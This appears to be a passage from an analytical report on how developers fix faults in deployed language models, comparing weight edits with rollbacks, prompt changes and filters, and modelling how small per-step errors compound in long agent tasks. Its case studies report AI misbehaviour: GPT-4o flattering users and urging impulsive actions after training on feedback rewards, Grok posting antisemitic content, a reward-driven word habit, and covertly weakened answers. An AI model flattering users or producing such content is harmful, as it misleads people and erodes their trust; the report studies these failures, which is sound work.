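| Weight edit | Finding the edit and testing widely | Restore the saved weights | Potentially every step of every task |

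Prompts can have side effects as well, since the model may apply a new rule where it doesn't belong. But a person can read the rule, narrow it or delete it. Adding 200 tokens to the instructions means processing 10,000 extra tokens over a 50-step task, unless the software can reuse earlier computation. A weight edit adds nothing to the prompt and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

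### Weight edits tested in agents

Few studies seem to have edited the weights of a model that acts as an agent. Those in the previous section mostly used an agent to repair another network. The clearest example of editing an agent itself is *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), which uses editing to change agents' ethical behaviour. It calls this Behavior Editing and introduces a benchmark, BehaviorBench, to measure the results.

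The edits could steer an agent towards a chosen behaviour in a particular scenario or shift its moral behaviour more generally. They could make agents more benevolent or more harmful. Editing can therefore affect what an agent does as well as which facts it states.

The broad shifts are promising for repair because a correction can carry over to new situations, but worrying because it can also disturb sound decisions. Choosing well in a scenario is also different from completing a long task with tools. After an edit, an agent could make the right ethical choice but have become worse at copying an order number or noticing an error message.

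The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers would edit a model, run the original and edited versions on the same long tasks, and count target errors and completed tasks. They should also include a version with a revised prompt, because most developers would try that first.

### How small side effects add up

A side effect that is hard to see in a test of single answers can matter much more in a long task. Suppose an edit spoils 1% of the steps that an agent would otherwise have got right. If errors are independent and one spoiled step ruins the task, the share of previously successful 50-step tasks that remain intact is

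0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. In a test of 200 separate answers, the same edit would cause only about two new errors. RepTran, the repair method for image classifiers, broke 1.5% of correct answers on average. If that rate applied to each step of an agent's work, only 47% of the tasks would survive.

Such an edit might still be worthwhile, so the comparison has to include the errors it prevents. If the original fault ruined 3% of steps and the edit removed it completely, the share of intact tasks would rise from 22% to 60%.

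The assumption that agents can't recover is often too pessimistic. Let e be the probability that a step puts the agent off track, and let r be the probability, at each later step, that it gets back on track. After n steps, the probability that it is off track is

P(off track) = e / (e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ)

With e at 1% and r at 10%, about 91% of 50-step tasks end on track. This falls to 74% with r at 2%, and to about 60% again with r at zero. As tasks get longer, the share on track keeps falling towards zero if there is no recovery, but with r at 10% it never drops below about 91%.

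Agents recover from some errors more often than others. The managing agent in the travel example corrected an arithmetic error but kept the wrong price, and no later step can reverse a completed payment. Damage can also carry over from one task to the next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from the state left by earlier work.

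Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe an experiment in which Chen and others moved a wrong claim, word for word, from a model's own reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which the model openly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An agent may therefore be worse at catching errors in its own reasoning than the same errors from other sources. Changing how the harness presents earlier work might improve recovery from errors without editing the model.

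Errors are probably not independent either. An edit is more likely to disturb some kinds of input than others. Suppose that it affects only the 10% of tasks that involve foreign currencies, and spoils 10% of their steps. The average is still 1% of all steps, but the share of intact tasks is now

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

For a given average error rate, varying the rate between tasks cannot lower the share of intact tasks, because (1 − p)⁵⁰ is a convex function of p. The 60% figure is therefore the worst case for this kind of variation. But the developer could not tell from the overall figure of 90% that nearly every foreign-currency task now fails, so they would need to test each kind of task separately.

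A quick first check is to give the edited model the saved history before each step of some successful runs and see whether it still chooses an acceptable action. If errors are independent and the true error rate is 1%, testing 300 steps gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. But the saved histories contain none of the edited model's own mistakes, so this check has the same weakness as teacher forcing and can't measure recovery. Measuring recovery requires running the agent on whole tasks. If it used to finish 70% of them and still finishes 60% of those after the edit, its success rate falls to 42%. Running 100 tasks before and after the edit would almost certainly reveal a drop that large.

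## How developers have fixed deployed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published accounts of faults that reached their users. In the five cases below, they restored an earlier version, changed instructions, corrected ordinary software or changed how they train later models. None of the developers mentioned a targeted weight edit. These accounts show what developers do when a fault is affecting users, which laboratory experiments can't. But the developers chose what to publish, and none tried a second remedy on the same fault for comparison.

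### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

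The fault came from training. The update combined several changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company explained more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

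OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. Afterwards it began adding tests for sycophancy and revising how it uses feedback in training.

A targeted repair would have helped little here. OpenAI could return to the previous week's version, which behaved acceptably, and lose only the update's other improvements. Finding and testing a weight edit to reduce flattery would probably have taken much longer than a day.

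### Three bugs outside Claude's weights

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had quietly changed the models. In Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company traced the complaints to three bugs in the software and servers that run Claude:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.
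- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Dropped tokens.** New code for choosing the next token exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware. The software sometimes discarded the most probable token. Anthropic restored the old code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

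The dropped tokens are the most instructive case for model repair, because a user could easily have mistaken them for a fault in the model. The network calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens as most probable. In August, engineers removed an earlier workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate method for finding the top tokens. They eventually replaced that method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

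The bug was in the software, so a search of Claude's weights would have found nothing wrong. Editing the weights to compensate might have done harm once the engineers fixed the software. A developer can guard against this mistake by running the same weights on a trusted implementation and comparing the probabilities before considering a repair.

Diagnosis was slow. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened an investigation in early September, about a month after the routing error began. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The team identified the problems only after numerous user reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. One programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals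 Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, a standard programming practice that checks small pieces of code separately and doesn't involve model weights.

### Grok's outdated instructions

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software around Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. During the 16 hours the update was live, Grok posted antisemitic comments, some of which invoked Hitler. xAI first worked to delete the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It also paused Grok's public replies.

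xAI later explained that the update had accidentally brought back outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. They included a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", which Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reproduces. The change also led Grok to draw on existing posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

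xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding weekend, and that Grok's training and source material probably played a part. If so, the instructions brought out a tendency already in the weights, and removing them left it there. Giving another model the same instructions would help separate the two causes, but xAI's explanation includes no such test.

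### The goblin habit

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company found in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. It did not find the cause until about March 2026. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

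OpenAI then compared answers to the same training problems. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality was higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused answers written by its models as training data.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. When employees noticed that the model kept mentioning goblins in the coding tool Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions.

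GPT-5.5 looks like a good candidate for a weight edit. Its habit of mentioning goblins was in the weights, it was narrow, and a developer could measure it by counting words. OpenAI knew how the habit had arisen and had no version of GPT-5.5 without it to go back to, but still chose a one-line instruction over a weight edit. Occasional mentions of goblins do little harm, so this choice is weak evidence of what a developer would do if the habit were dangerous and instructions failed to suppress it.

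### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported another decline in quality in March and April 2026. Anthropic again found three causes, which it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it released code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the bug, and fixed it on 10 April.

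The remaining change was an attempt to correct Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to write too much. Anthropic used training, prompting and product changes to shorten the model's output. One new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The line passed several weeks of internal testing, but performance later fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, four days after release.

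The earlier tests had missed this side effect. Anthropic found the harmful line by deleting lines from the prompt one at a time and measuring the result. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who appreciated the company's report but did not trust that it covered every problem.

### The remedies side by side

| Case | Symptom | Time until diagnosis or fix | Cause | First remedy | Final remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
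| GPT-4o, 2025 | Sycophancy | 2 days after full release to recognise it | Training rewards | New system prompt | Rollback, then changes to training and tests |
| Claude, 2025 | Worse answers, stray characters | 8 to 30 days to the first fix of each bug | Routing, server settings, compiler | Corrected routing, restored old code | Exact token selection, more sensitive tests |
| Grok, 2025 | Antisemitic posts | 16 hours until the pause | Outdated instructions, perhaps also training | Deletion, filtering, pause | Removal of the instructions, restructured code |
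| Goblins, 2025–26 | Odd word habit | About 4 months to find the cause | Training reward | Personality retired | New rewards and data, an instruction for GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Weaker, forgetful coding | 4 to 34 days to each fix | Default setting, code, system prompt | Clearer display of the setting | Changes reversed, bug fixed |

Only the sycophancy and the goblins clearly came from training, though Grok's posts may have come partly from it. Five published incidents are far too few to estimate how often faults lie in the weights, but they show that complaints about a "worse model" can have causes that no weight edit would fix.

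### Whether anyone has edited a production model

The closest thing to a targeted weight edit in these developers' publications was a set of hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The limits applied to requests about developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the original description, which said they would work through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" and similar methods. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes adapters such as LoRA. It is unclear from the description which methods Anthropic actually used.

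Anthropic expected its covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected to receiving deliberately weakened answers without being told, and the company soon made the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The affected requests now go to an Opus model instead. The episode suggests that Anthropic considered narrow interventions inside a large production model practical. It is not evidence that such interventions can repair a model, because making answers worse is much easier than correcting them without side effects.

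Developers may also have edited weights without reporting it. They usually publish an incident report after users have noticed a fault, so they would have no reason to write one about an edit that worked before release. OpenAI admits that its release notes for the sycophantic update contained too little information. Its major updates also combine many small adjustments to training, and outsiders would not know if a weight edit were among them.

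Some evidence suggests that developers are not making undisclosed edits. OpenAI described its remedies in the goblin case in detail without mentioning an edit, and it had no obvious reason to leave one out. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2024), said that tens of thousands of servers loaded the same Claude 3 file, which never changed after launch. If accurate, his statement rules out silent edits to that model, but not an edited file released as a new version. Weight edits therefore do not seem to be the usual response to faults that become public. How often developers use them before release is unknown.

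### Why developers prefer other remedies

An earlier version of a model has already passed the developer's tests and served real users. An edited model is new, so it would have to go through testing again. At OpenAI, this process consisted of automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. The sycophantic update had gone through the same process, so passing it would give only limited reassurance about a hurried edit.

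Instructions and filters are also faster to change than weights. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt in one night, but replacing the model took about a day, and distributing an edited model would presumably take as long. Filters are also easy to loosen. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless ones. Anthropic kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. A developer can't as easily weaken a weight edit by a chosen amount and predict the effect.

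Large developers also run many models at once. The length limit in Claude Code affected three models, and correcting a habit shared by all three would take three weight edits and three rounds of testing. Editing is also a problem when products share weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 use the same weights with different safeguards. An edit to those weights would change both products, while a filter can apply to one.

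New releases shorten the useful life of an edit. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a developer would have to recompute or at least retest an edit after each one. But a corrected reward or dataset carries over to later models. The goblins persisted through several releases, so a new version does not by itself remove a fault if the developer keeps training with the same reward.

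A developer can also hold off on releasing a model. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### When a targeted edit would have the advantage

A developer can roll back a model only if it controls the servers. If GPT-4o had been an open model, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies on other people's computers. The commentator Roetzer raised this problem in an article from the Marketing AI Institute. The developer could publish a corrected model, but users who had adapted the old one would have to repeat that work. A small edit might apply directly to their copies, though they would need to test it there. It would be easy to download, since the edit that reduced looping in Qwen3.5-0.8B would fit in less than a megabyte.

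Distributing an edit would help users who lack the data or hardware to retrain a model, but it would not stop anyone who prefers the faulty version from keeping it. A small adapter that the developer has fine-tuned is also easy to distribute, so the edit would still have to work better than the adapter.

A weight edit could also help in products that don't use the developer's system prompt. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely addressed this through the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and left training changes for future releases. Companies that build products on these models write their own system prompts, so their products may not get that correction. An edit to the weights would apply to all of those products, but so would any side effects.

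Users can also remove some instructions. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, which is harmless because those lines address a habit of word choice. If an instruction suppressed dangerous behaviour and the software ran on the user's computer, the developer would have a much better reason to correct the weights instead.
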